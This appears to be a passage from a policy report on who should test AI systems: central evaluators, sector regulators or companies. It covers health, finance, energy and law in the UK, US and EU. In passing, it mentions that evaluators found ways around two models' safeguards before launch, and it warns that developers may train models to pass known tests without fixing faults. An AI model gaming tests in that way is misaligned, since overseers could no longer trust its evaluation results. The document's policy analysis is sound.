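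The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. British and American evaluators concentrate on much the same risks. A developer could comply with the code without testing whether patients understand its chatbot.

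### Health: what the maker says the software is for

Medical regulators have some of the strongest testing powers of any sector, but those powers apply only to medical devices. In the US and the UK, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Makers of higher-risk devices must provide evidence of safety and performance before selling them.

US medical device law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information without analysing medical images or signals, advise a professional rather than a patient, and let the professional review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its reading of these conditions. It said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when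 only one is clinically appropriate.

Google's eye-screening system would count as a device under this test because it reads photographs. A tool like Penda Health's AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's written notes, could be exempt from the device rules if it explained its advice well enough. The exemption relies on the professional to judge the advice, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial often judged it poorly.

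Similar products can differ in whether they have FDA authorisation. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis, after hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model without authorisation. Authorisation doesn't mean that anyone has tested a device in a hospital like the one buying it, or even evaluated its clinical effectiveness.

General chatbots mostly stay outside medical device rules because their makers don't offer them for a medical purpose. This is why OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" matters legally. A disclaimer doesn't settle the question, since the FDA can also consider how a company advertises and sells a product. In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) similarly considered general-purpose language models unlikely to be devices if their developers made no medical claims, and models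 adapted for medical purposes likely to be. As a result, developers can release a chatbot that millions may ask about their health without first running a trial like the Oxford one, in which ordinary people described symptoms.

In the US, AI scribes usually count as documentation software and need no FDA review. NHS England's 2025 guidance classes scribes that summarise a consultation as likely medical devices, in at least the lowest risk class, but makers can usually certify products in that class themselves.

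In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 also puts a duty on the deployer. A health organisation must assess the clinical risks of a new IT system in its own setting, record the hazards and have a qualified clinician oversee the work. A hospital following the standard should ask, for example, what happens if a doctor pastes a note into the wrong file. But the standard doesn't set a number of test cases, and a hospital could complete the assessment without running a silent trial.

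US hospitals have no equivalent national duty. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that recommends local validation and monitoring. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but this duty doesn't cover AI scribes that aren't medical devices.

The MHRA has also tried testing products together with their makers through its AI Airlock, which began in 2024. The programme takes a few AI products at a time and examines problems that existing device rules handle poorly. The first group included a language model that answers questions from clinical guidelines and a system for monitoring other AI tools after hospitals install them. A second group, announced in October 2025, included AI note-taking. The regulator can learn from the Airlock what evidence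 to ask for, but participation is voluntary and does not mean a product is approved for sale.

### Finance: broad duties, little about generative AI

US banks have followed official advice on testing their models since 2011. In April 2026 three banking regulators replaced that advice with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, which describes much of what a deployer would need to do. Under SR 26-2, someone independent enough to object should examine a model, usually before its first use. The bank should then compare the model's output with real outcomes and keep checking whether customers, products or markets have changed.

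SR 26-2 also covers several of the failures described earlier. It states that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and that similar models can carry different risks at different banks. It tells banks to consider what happens when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. A bank that buys a model should still validate and monitor it, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

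But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For the bank in the earlier examples, the guidance covers the credit model that predicts defaults but not the assistant that talks to customers. If the assistant starts explaining or acting on the credit model's predictions, the bank has validation guidance for only part of the combined system. The Federal Reserve says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, so banks can't ignore these tools but have to work out the tests themselves.

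The SR 26-2 guidance also isn't binding, even for ordinary models. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. Banks therefore have a reason to test their models, but examiners can't use SR 26-2 to require it.

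Bank regulators knew they had left a gap. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* that the regulators planned to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request would collect views but would not require any testing.

In trading, the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to keep automatic limits on the orders they send to exchanges and to review those controls regularly. The rule applies whatever technology produces the orders, so it would cover an AI agent. The limits would reduce the damage from a faulty agent, but the rule doesn't require anyone to test how the agent makes decisions.

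Britain has few rules specifically for AI in finance, but some of its general rules cover more of what happens after deployment. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether retail customers get good outcomes and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand what firms tell them. One natural way for the bank to meet the duty would be a user trial like the one in which its customers misunderstood a correct answer about withdrawal charges. Because the duty requires testing only "where appropriate", the bank judges whether it needs such a trial.

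The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects larger banks to validate and monitor their models. Its principles, in effect since May 2024, apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They cover models with qualitative output, whereas SR 26-2 covers only models that produce quantitative estimates, so the British wording is easier to apply to a language model.

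Firms that want help can apply to the FCA's AI Live Testing programme. The first group joined in late 2025, and the FCA planned a second for April 2026. Firms test systems that are close to launch, and the regulator and a technical adviser help them decide what to measure. This testing is closer to real workplace conditions than anything a central evaluator does. The programme reaches only firms that volunteer, and they remain responsible for the results.

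Regulators need a different power to deal with faults shared across firms, because no single bank can inspect a supplier that serves fifty others. Since January 2025 the UK has had a regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the financial regulators can make it test its resilience, report incidents and show how it would recover. The regime mainly addresses disruption, so it suits a cloud outage better than a model that keeps running but gives ten firms the same bad advice.

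The regime also has no effect until the Treasury designates a supplier. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none a year after the regime began. It also accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, but the Bank of England rejected that criticism. The EU moved faster under a similar law, designating 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

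### Energy: rules for the grid, not for the forecast

Energy regulators focus on keeping the power on and have said much less about the software that helps do so. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and US grid operators can face large fines for breaking them. The standards require operators to plan for the next day and to reassess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, whatever method they use.

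One NERC standard requires operators to try software changes to the most important control systems in a test environment first, where technically possible, to make sure the changes don't weaken cybersecurity. An upgrade could pass that test and still count a holiday twice, an error ERCOT reported in its own upgraded program. NERC has no mandatory standard for validating AI demand forecasts.

This may be less dangerous than it sounds, because a grid operator learns within a day how wrong its forecast was. Few hospitals or law firms get such quick and complete feedback. Reserves also protect customers from moderate errors. But in rare conditions such as Winter Storm Elliott, daily feedback arrives too late.

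New York introduced its reporting rule for utilities in September 2026. The reports could eventually show whether the public record is short because few failures happen or because few are disclosed. But reporting starts only after a system is in use, and the rule covers only one state's utilities.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends that companies set clear responsibilities, assess risks and make sure people can intervene, in proportion to the harm a system could do. The guidance adds no new legal duties, but companies must still meet their licence conditions. If an energy supplier's chatbot treated customers unfairly, Ofgem could act under those conditions without a specific rule about chatbots.

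### Law: checking the filing, not the tool

Courts hold people responsible for what they file but don't approve the research tools they use. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. Although the rule long predates language models, it was enough to punish the lawyers in *Mata*.

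Courts differ on whether a filing needs a declaration about AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a conventional source. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when a filing contains AI-generated content. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate but decided against it in 2024.

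Lawyers can declare that they used AI without checking its output. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, could have declared that he had used ChatGPT and still filed the fake cases. Starr's certificate was more useful because it specifically mentioned checking. Under the *Ayinde* ruling, law firms and barristers' chambers in England and Wales should already be taking their own measures. In 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure there, consulted on whether the courts need further rules.

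The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has come closer to approving an AI system. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The regulator first sought assurance about how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. Clients must approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the results.

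The regulator scrutinized Garfield.Law because it was applying to become a law firm. An established firm can buy an AI research assistant without showing the regulator anything. A company that offers legal information to the public but isn't a law firm may have no legal regulator. New York City didn't need anyone's approval to launch its business chatbot.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act comes closest to assigning a duty at every stage. It distinguishes between the company that supplies a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built for some purpose, and the deployer that uses the system at work. One organisation can have more than one role. For example, a bank that builds its own loan-scoring system on a model it has bought is both the system's provider and its deployer.

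The supplier of the general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Only suppliers of the most powerful models must also test for the severe risks described above. The next set of duties depends on whether the finished system is "high-risk", a category that the Act defines mostly by use:

| Sector | Examples of high-risk uses | Examples outside the category |
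|---|---|---|
| Health | Many AI medical devices; triage of emergency patients | A general chatbot not intended for medical use |
| Finance | Scoring people's creditworthiness; pricing life and health insurance | Fraud detection; a bank's customer service assistant |
| Energy | Safety components in the supply of electricity or gas | Probably an ordinary demand forecast |
| Law | Helping a judge to research or apply the law | A lawyer's research assistant |

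The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance for its intended purpose. The system's data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, which should reduce context failures. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. For most of the listed uses, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside examiner.

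The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the provider about serious problems. It must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score customers, must assess the system's effect on people's rights. None of these duties clearly requires the deployer to validate the system on its own cases. A hospital that followed every instruction could still miss a fault like the JPEG and PNG mismatch in Toronto.

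A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to score loan applicants can't hold the supplier responsible for not having tested it as a credit model.

Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Existing medical device law still applies.

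### Who must test at each stage

The table covers the base model, the product built on it, the product's use in one organisation, and monitoring afterwards. "Nobody" means no rule specifically requires a test. An organisation that skips testing may still have to pay compensation or answer to its regulator if something goes wrong.

| Sector | Model | Product | Local use | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
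| Health | EU: developers of the most powerful models, for severe risks. UK and US: nobody | Makers of medical devices, with self-certification for the lowest-risk ones. General chatbots: nobody | England: NHS organisations must assess clinical risks. US: nobody | Device makers. General chatbots: nobody, outside the EU's rules for developers |
| Finance | As for health | EU: providers of credit-scoring systems, from December 2027. US generative AI: nobody | UK: firms must test customers' understanding where appropriate. US: brokers must limit automated orders; for a bank's chatbot, nobody | UK: firms must monitor customers' outcomes. US: brokers must review their trading controls; for a bank's chatbot, nobody |
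| Energy | As for health | EU: providers of safety components, from December 2027. Demand forecasts: probably nobody | US: grid operators must test some changes for cybersecurity. Accuracy of forecasts: nobody | New York: utilities have a reporting duty. Elsewhere: mostly nobody |
| Law | As for health | EU: providers of tools for judges, from December 2027. Lawyers' tools: nobody | Lawyers must check each filing. Testing the tool itself: nobody | Nobody; courts and opposing lawyers find errors case by case |

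## How should testing be divided between central evaluators and sector regulators?

Governments could fill the gaps in today's rules in four ways. Central evaluators could do most of the testing, or sector regulators could. The two could split it, with central evaluators testing models and sector regulators overseeing tests of each use. Or governments could make developers, suppliers and deployers prove that their systems are safe, and have public bodies audit the proof. Most people want some combination of these, but they disagree about who should do most of the testing.

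### The case for each arrangement

Every bank and hospital that buys a model also gets its faults, so one good central test can protect them all. Skilled testers are scarce, and a government can more easily gather them in one place than in a dozen. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes close to favoring central testing. According to MLex, it wants a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI, as Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes.

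Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which a peer wanted the existing AI Security Institute to be able to delay or prevent launches. The peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway.

These proposals mostly concern models and wouldn't have a central body check each clinic's record system. The Ada Lovelace Institute had itself concluded in earlier research that evaluations alone can't establish the safety of products built on a model, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

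Supporters of sector testing focus on the product and the people using it. The British government's policy is that regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated this in an April parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The academic project PROBabLE Futures (2025) supports the reasoning behind the policy, though it doesn't argue for the policy itself. It says general language models are extremely hard to test and calls for continuing evaluation in the setting where people use them.

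Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's equality regulator, gave Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights an example of why local knowledge matters (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). The tax authority had used what she described as AI to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person hadn't left permanently. Some may have come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Someone who knew how people travel in Ireland might have predicted the border problem, but a general test of the software would probably have missed it.

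At the same hearing, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. This is closer to dividing the work between the two levels, and the best argument for it is that each side does the part it can do well. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also combines the two levels. His *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models "before wider deployment". It also said that the Bank requires the banks it supervises to prove, through stress tests and simulated attacks, that they can withstand a cyber attack.

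That requirement is one way to make companies supply the proof. Developers and deployers have the models, the records and the staff, and can test a system before it harms anyone. They also profit from it, so there is a case for making them pay for the tests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. It says developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee also wants a new AI regulator, and *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that its remit would cover the entire supply chain.

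Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the AI Security Institute help build up an industry of private assurance firms, which test AI systems for customers, to check companies' claims. The institute already gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other countries' institutes use. They suggest that it could also help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, could then certify firms that meet those requirements. Giving the institute this role would need a political decision to widen its remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

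### What British politicians are proposing

Britain has debated these choices unusually openly in 2026. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's rules. They include the lack of legal powers to access models and stop deployments, and the lack of requirements for safety evidence before release, independent checks of developers' claims, and incident reports. The committee proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It called the AI Security Institute's work invaluable but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator" and that developers need not act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

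Nearly all of these ten gaps concern developers. Incident reports and clearer liability would help a hospital too, but none of the gaps specifically concerns testing a system where people use it. The committee plans further reports on AI adoption, which could cover such testing.

Ministers have resisted a testing law but not entirely ruled one out. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). In October, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) reported that Narayan didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But in a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

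Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry about losing access to foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, which has an AI law. The difference of four percentage points is fairly small, and other laws or commercial reasons may explain part of it. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so developers might be quicker to skip it.

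The government has also sought some powers through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled in October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is intended to establish how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that secondary legislation will set out the details. Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make developers test their models. The developer of a model used by an energy company could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November.

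These powers would link a sector to the developer of the model it uses, which few British rules do. But they concern security, so they would do little about errors such as a demand forecast that counts a holiday twice.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for international talks: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He wants developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check how they manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Bailey, the Bank of England governor, has similar priorities, and warned that powerful systems must be understood and controlled before regulation is addressed (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Both men are mainly discussing what frontier models could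 do to a country. A hospital's alert threshold is a separate problem that an international agreement on frontier models might not address.

### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements. Legal power refers to the UK as it stands.

| | Central testing | Sector testing | Split | Proof by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Good while developers cooperate | Usually only through finished products | Good centrally, weaker in sectors | Full for developers, limited for deployers |
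| Knowledge of the work | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong at the deployer |
| Duplication | Low | High | Low | High unless companies share results |
| Speed | Fast for models, slow for thousands of uses | Slow | Moderate, with delays between levels | Fast |
| Legal power | None to compel access | Strong in some sectors | Only in the sector half | Patchy |
| Incentives | Independent, but relies on developers' goodwill | Independent, but may also have to promote growth | Each level may assume the other has tested | Companies benefit from good results |
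| Seeing faults across sectors | Good if incident reports arrive | Weak | Good if incident reports arrive | Weak |

Duplication can make testing impractical. Suppose 200 hospitals buy the same assistant. Testing the model thoroughly takes 1,000 hours, and checking one hospital's connections and procedures takes 50. The total is 210,000 hours if every hospital does both, but 11,000 if one body tests the model and each hospital checks only its own set-up.

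A central evaluator could also do all 11,000 hours of testing itself, but those hours cover only one product. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts. If a hundred of them each spent 1,500 hours a year only on this testing, they could cover about 14 such products a year. Testing every use centrally is therefore unrealistic, whether or not the experts understand hospitals.

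Sector regulators are also short of resources, and some have far less than others. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson said the equality regulator's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. She thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together.

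Ofcom's staffing shows that a sector regulator can acquire the skills, so regulators that lack them need money and time to do the same. But it would be wasteful for all 13 to hire people who can probe a frontier model. A regulator that can call on a central team needs only enough expertise to ask good questions and understand the answers. Narayan argued that laws need capable institutions to enforce them, citing early British laws to protect children in factories. Those laws achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

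How well audits of companies' own evidence work depends on how often auditors inspect it. Suppose a company can save £200,000 by skipping a proper test, and auditors inspect 5% of deployments a year. Even if they always notice a missing test, the fine would have to exceed £4 million before a company that cared only about money would expect to lose by skipping it. Companies also worry about their reputation and lawsuits, but a duty to hold evidence can still be weak if nobody asks to see it. Assurance firms could carry out more checks than a public body, but a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to fail the developer's product.

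The split avoids much of this duplication and puts each test with people who can do it. Its main weakness is that each level may assume the other has run a test. A central evaluator might test whether a model reads fee tables correctly and assume that banks will check what happens when a table is missing, while the banks assume that the central tests covered it. To prevent this, somebody has to write down who is responsible for each test.

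### Who could have found the earlier failures?

The Oxford trial of medical chatbots needed 1,298 people, and tests of the models alone didn't predict its results. A developer could have run a similar trial, and so could the AI Security Institute, which already does large studies with human participants. Finishing it before release would have been difficult, because Bean and colleagues took about three months to collect their data and a central evaluator may have a model for only a few weeks. Evaluators could run a smaller trial in that time, or run a full one soon after release and apply the lessons to the next model. The medicines regulator could have helped doctors write the cases, but it had no clear power to require a trial.

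Epic's sepsis score was too narrow a system for a frontier model evaluation, but any hospital could have found in 2018 that it missed most sepsis cases by testing it without showing staff the alerts before putting it into use. In the Michigan study, the score caught about a third of patients with sepsis. At that rate, 50 such patients would usually have been enough to show that it caught fewer than half. A medical regulator could also have required Epic to supply results from several hospitals before selling the score. Instead, the main warning came from university researchers in 2021.

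Invented citations are the strongest case for testing models centrally. An evaluator can ask a model for court decisions on a thousand questions and look each one up automatically, before any lawyer uses the model. Courts can find the same fault only after someone has filed a fake case. The AI Security Institute didn't yet exist when the lawyer Steven Schwartz consulted ChatGPT in early 2023. OpenAI already warned users that the chatbot might produce incorrect information, but he still relied on its answers. A measured rate of invented citations, sent to courts and law firms with an instruction to look up every citation, would have been more useful than a general warning.

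Tests of a single firm don't reveal herding, so the Bank of England is studying it with simulations. The Bank would need firms to supply details of the models they use, and central evaluators could help by measuring how often different models make the same decision when given the same news. According to HFW's summary, the Treasury Committee is concerned about both herding and reliance on a small number of US technology firms. MLex reports that the committee wanted AI firms critical to the financial system to be under regulatory oversight by the end of 2026.

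No single arrangement would have found all four failures early. Central tests suit faults that a model shows in every sector, such as inventing a legal case. The hospital was best placed to find that the sepsis score performed poorly on its own patients, and a regulator's main job would have been to make sure that somebody checked. For herding, the regulator has to do much of the testing itself. These differences favour dividing testing between central evaluators and sector regulators, and requiring companies to produce evidence. The chatbot trial is harder to assign, because several organisations could have run it but none was required to.

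### What aviation and medicine do with components

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, compared independent tests of AI models with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter. Both industries distinguish a component from the final product, but in different ways.

Aviation regulators certify an engine separately from the aircraft. The engine maker states the engine's operating limits, such as temperatures and speeds, and explains how to install it. The aircraft maker must then show that the engine works safely in that aircraft. It doesn't have to repeat every engine test, but it can't treat the engine's certificate as proof that the aircraft is safe. If airlines later find a fault, the regulator can order a repair on every aircraft with that engine.

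The first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when engineers skip the second step. In 1996 it used navigation software that had worked on the older Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside for it. The software failed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. This was a context failure that a ground test using the new rocket's planned flight path would have revealed, but nobody had run one. The backup unit offered no protection because it ran the same software and failed in the same way. Similarly, ten investment firms gain little from each other's caution if they all use one model.

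Under US guidance, a company that builds purchased software into a medical device remains responsible for the device's safety, even though it doesn't control how the supplier develops that software. Suppliers can send confidential details to the Food and Drug Administration in a "master file", which the regulator can consult when it reviews a device without showing it to the device's maker. A similar file for a language model could give sector regulators the information they need without requiring developers to share it with every customer.

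Medicines are a weaker precedent for central approval of models. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, based on trials in patients. The equivalent for AI would be to approve a model for a stated use, such as summarising consultations in a clinic. At the hearing, Breeze questioned the comparison itself, asking whether AI is closer to pharmaceuticals or to electricity, a general technology whose uses governments leave to each sector.

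Language models are also harder to certify as components than engines. An engine's maker can list the conditions it will meet, but nobody can list everything that users might type. Developers may also update a model several times a year, whereas a regulator must accept any change to an engine's design. A certificate for a model should therefore name the exact version and the tests it passed. Certifying a model simply as "safe for medical use" would encourage hospitals to skip their own checks.

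### What the two levels need to tell each other

Dividing testing between central evaluators and sector regulators works only if they exchange information, and at present the sectors seem to pass little to the central evaluators. In March 2026 an MP asked how the AI Security Institute systematically learns about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described information-sharing with AI developers and said that the institute passes its insights to government departments. It did not mention any way for a power company or a hospital to report to the institute.

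Central evaluators should pass on what they know about a model's limits in terms a deployer can use. A hospital needs to know that a model often sounds confident when it is wrong, or fails to mention a missing file, but it doesn't need the details of a weapons test. Test conditions also matter. In its August cyber tests, the AI Security Institute turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most a model could do, so the results don't apply directly to ordinary customers, as eWeek points out. Commercial secrecy can also limit what evaluators share. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence.

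When a model is updated, the developer or supplier has to tell deployers which version they have, what has changed and when the old version will be withdrawn. A small clinic can look for common faults within days, so even two weeks' overlap between versions would let it run a basic comparison. A bank that wants to repeat a user trial would need longer. Developers should still be able to fix a dangerous security hole at once and explain afterwards.

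Incident reports would let a central evaluator see patterns that no single deployer could see. Suppose a fault appears once in 20,000 conversations, and 40 clinics each have 500 conversations a day. One clinic would see the fault about once every 40 days and might take it for bad luck. If all 40 clinics reported every case, the evaluator would learn of about 40 in the same period. Even if staff reported only one case in ten, the evaluator would receive about four similar reports, which would be enough to start an investigation.

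In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer moved an amendment to the cyber bill that would have required incident reports to state whether the incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to the sector. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that the amendment would have covered failures whose impact had been mitigated or prevented. Including these is a good idea, because a corrected forecast or an incorrect citation that someone caught can reveal the same fault as one that did harm. To be useful, reports would also need to give the model's version, so that investigators could tell whether 40 clinics had the same problem. Burnham's principle of rapid reporting covers developers, but deployers would be the first to discover many of these failures.

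Central evaluators should update their tests based on what sectors learn. After the Oxford trial, for example, a medical regulator could ask the AI Security Institute to give models incomplete descriptions of symptoms and score the questions the models ask. To prevent such requests from being ignored, central evaluators could adopt a rule from US transport safety. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. Under this rule, an evaluator would keep control of its own programme, and the public could see which warnings it had decided not to act on. Evaluators should keep some of the new test cases secret, or developers may train models to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

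### Small deployers and general chatbots

A clinic with five staff can't demand a developer's test results or negotiate a contract that shares liability fairly. If the law made every deployer prove its system safe, small organisations would either copy the supplier's assurances or avoid useful tools. The supplier should provide evidence about the product, including results from similar organisations, so that the clinic would have to check only its own set-up.

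The assurance firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to encourage could test a product once and sell the same report to many clinics. A sector regulator could also publish a short set of local checks so practice managers don't have to invent their own. Accreditation would help buyers identify competent firms, but a certified firm can still test the wrong thing, as Ontario did when it gave accuracy only 4% of the score for AI scribes.

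General chatbots are harder to assign to a regulator. Regulation at the point of use assumes that an organisation such as a bank or hospital has deployed the system, but no such organisation is involved when someone at home asks ChatGPT about chest pain. Breeze told the human rights committee that some chatbots and image generators don't fall clearly within Ofcom's online safety powers, and that regulators would have to work out who deals with companion chatbots and who deals with therapy chatbots. Ofcom, the equality regulator and the data protection regulator all lack the power to refuse approval to a new AI product before launch.

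Responsibility for testing chatbots could be divided by the subject of the conversation. Dividing it by product name would miss most of the problem, since people ask the same chatbot about symptoms, pensions and evictions. A developer whose chatbot answers a very large number of health questions would have to run user trials on them, with the medical regulator choosing the cases and a central evaluator checking the methods. Financial and legal regulators could do the same for their subjects. The central evaluator would be responsible for any subject that no other regulator covers.

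Britain would need a new law to require such trials, because its medical regulator can't order them for a product outside its remit. The human rights committee's proposed AI Bill could provide one. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government's deadline for responding to the committee has passed without any commitments. Until such a law passes, the developers of general chatbots will mostly decide for themselves whether to test what people understand from the answers.
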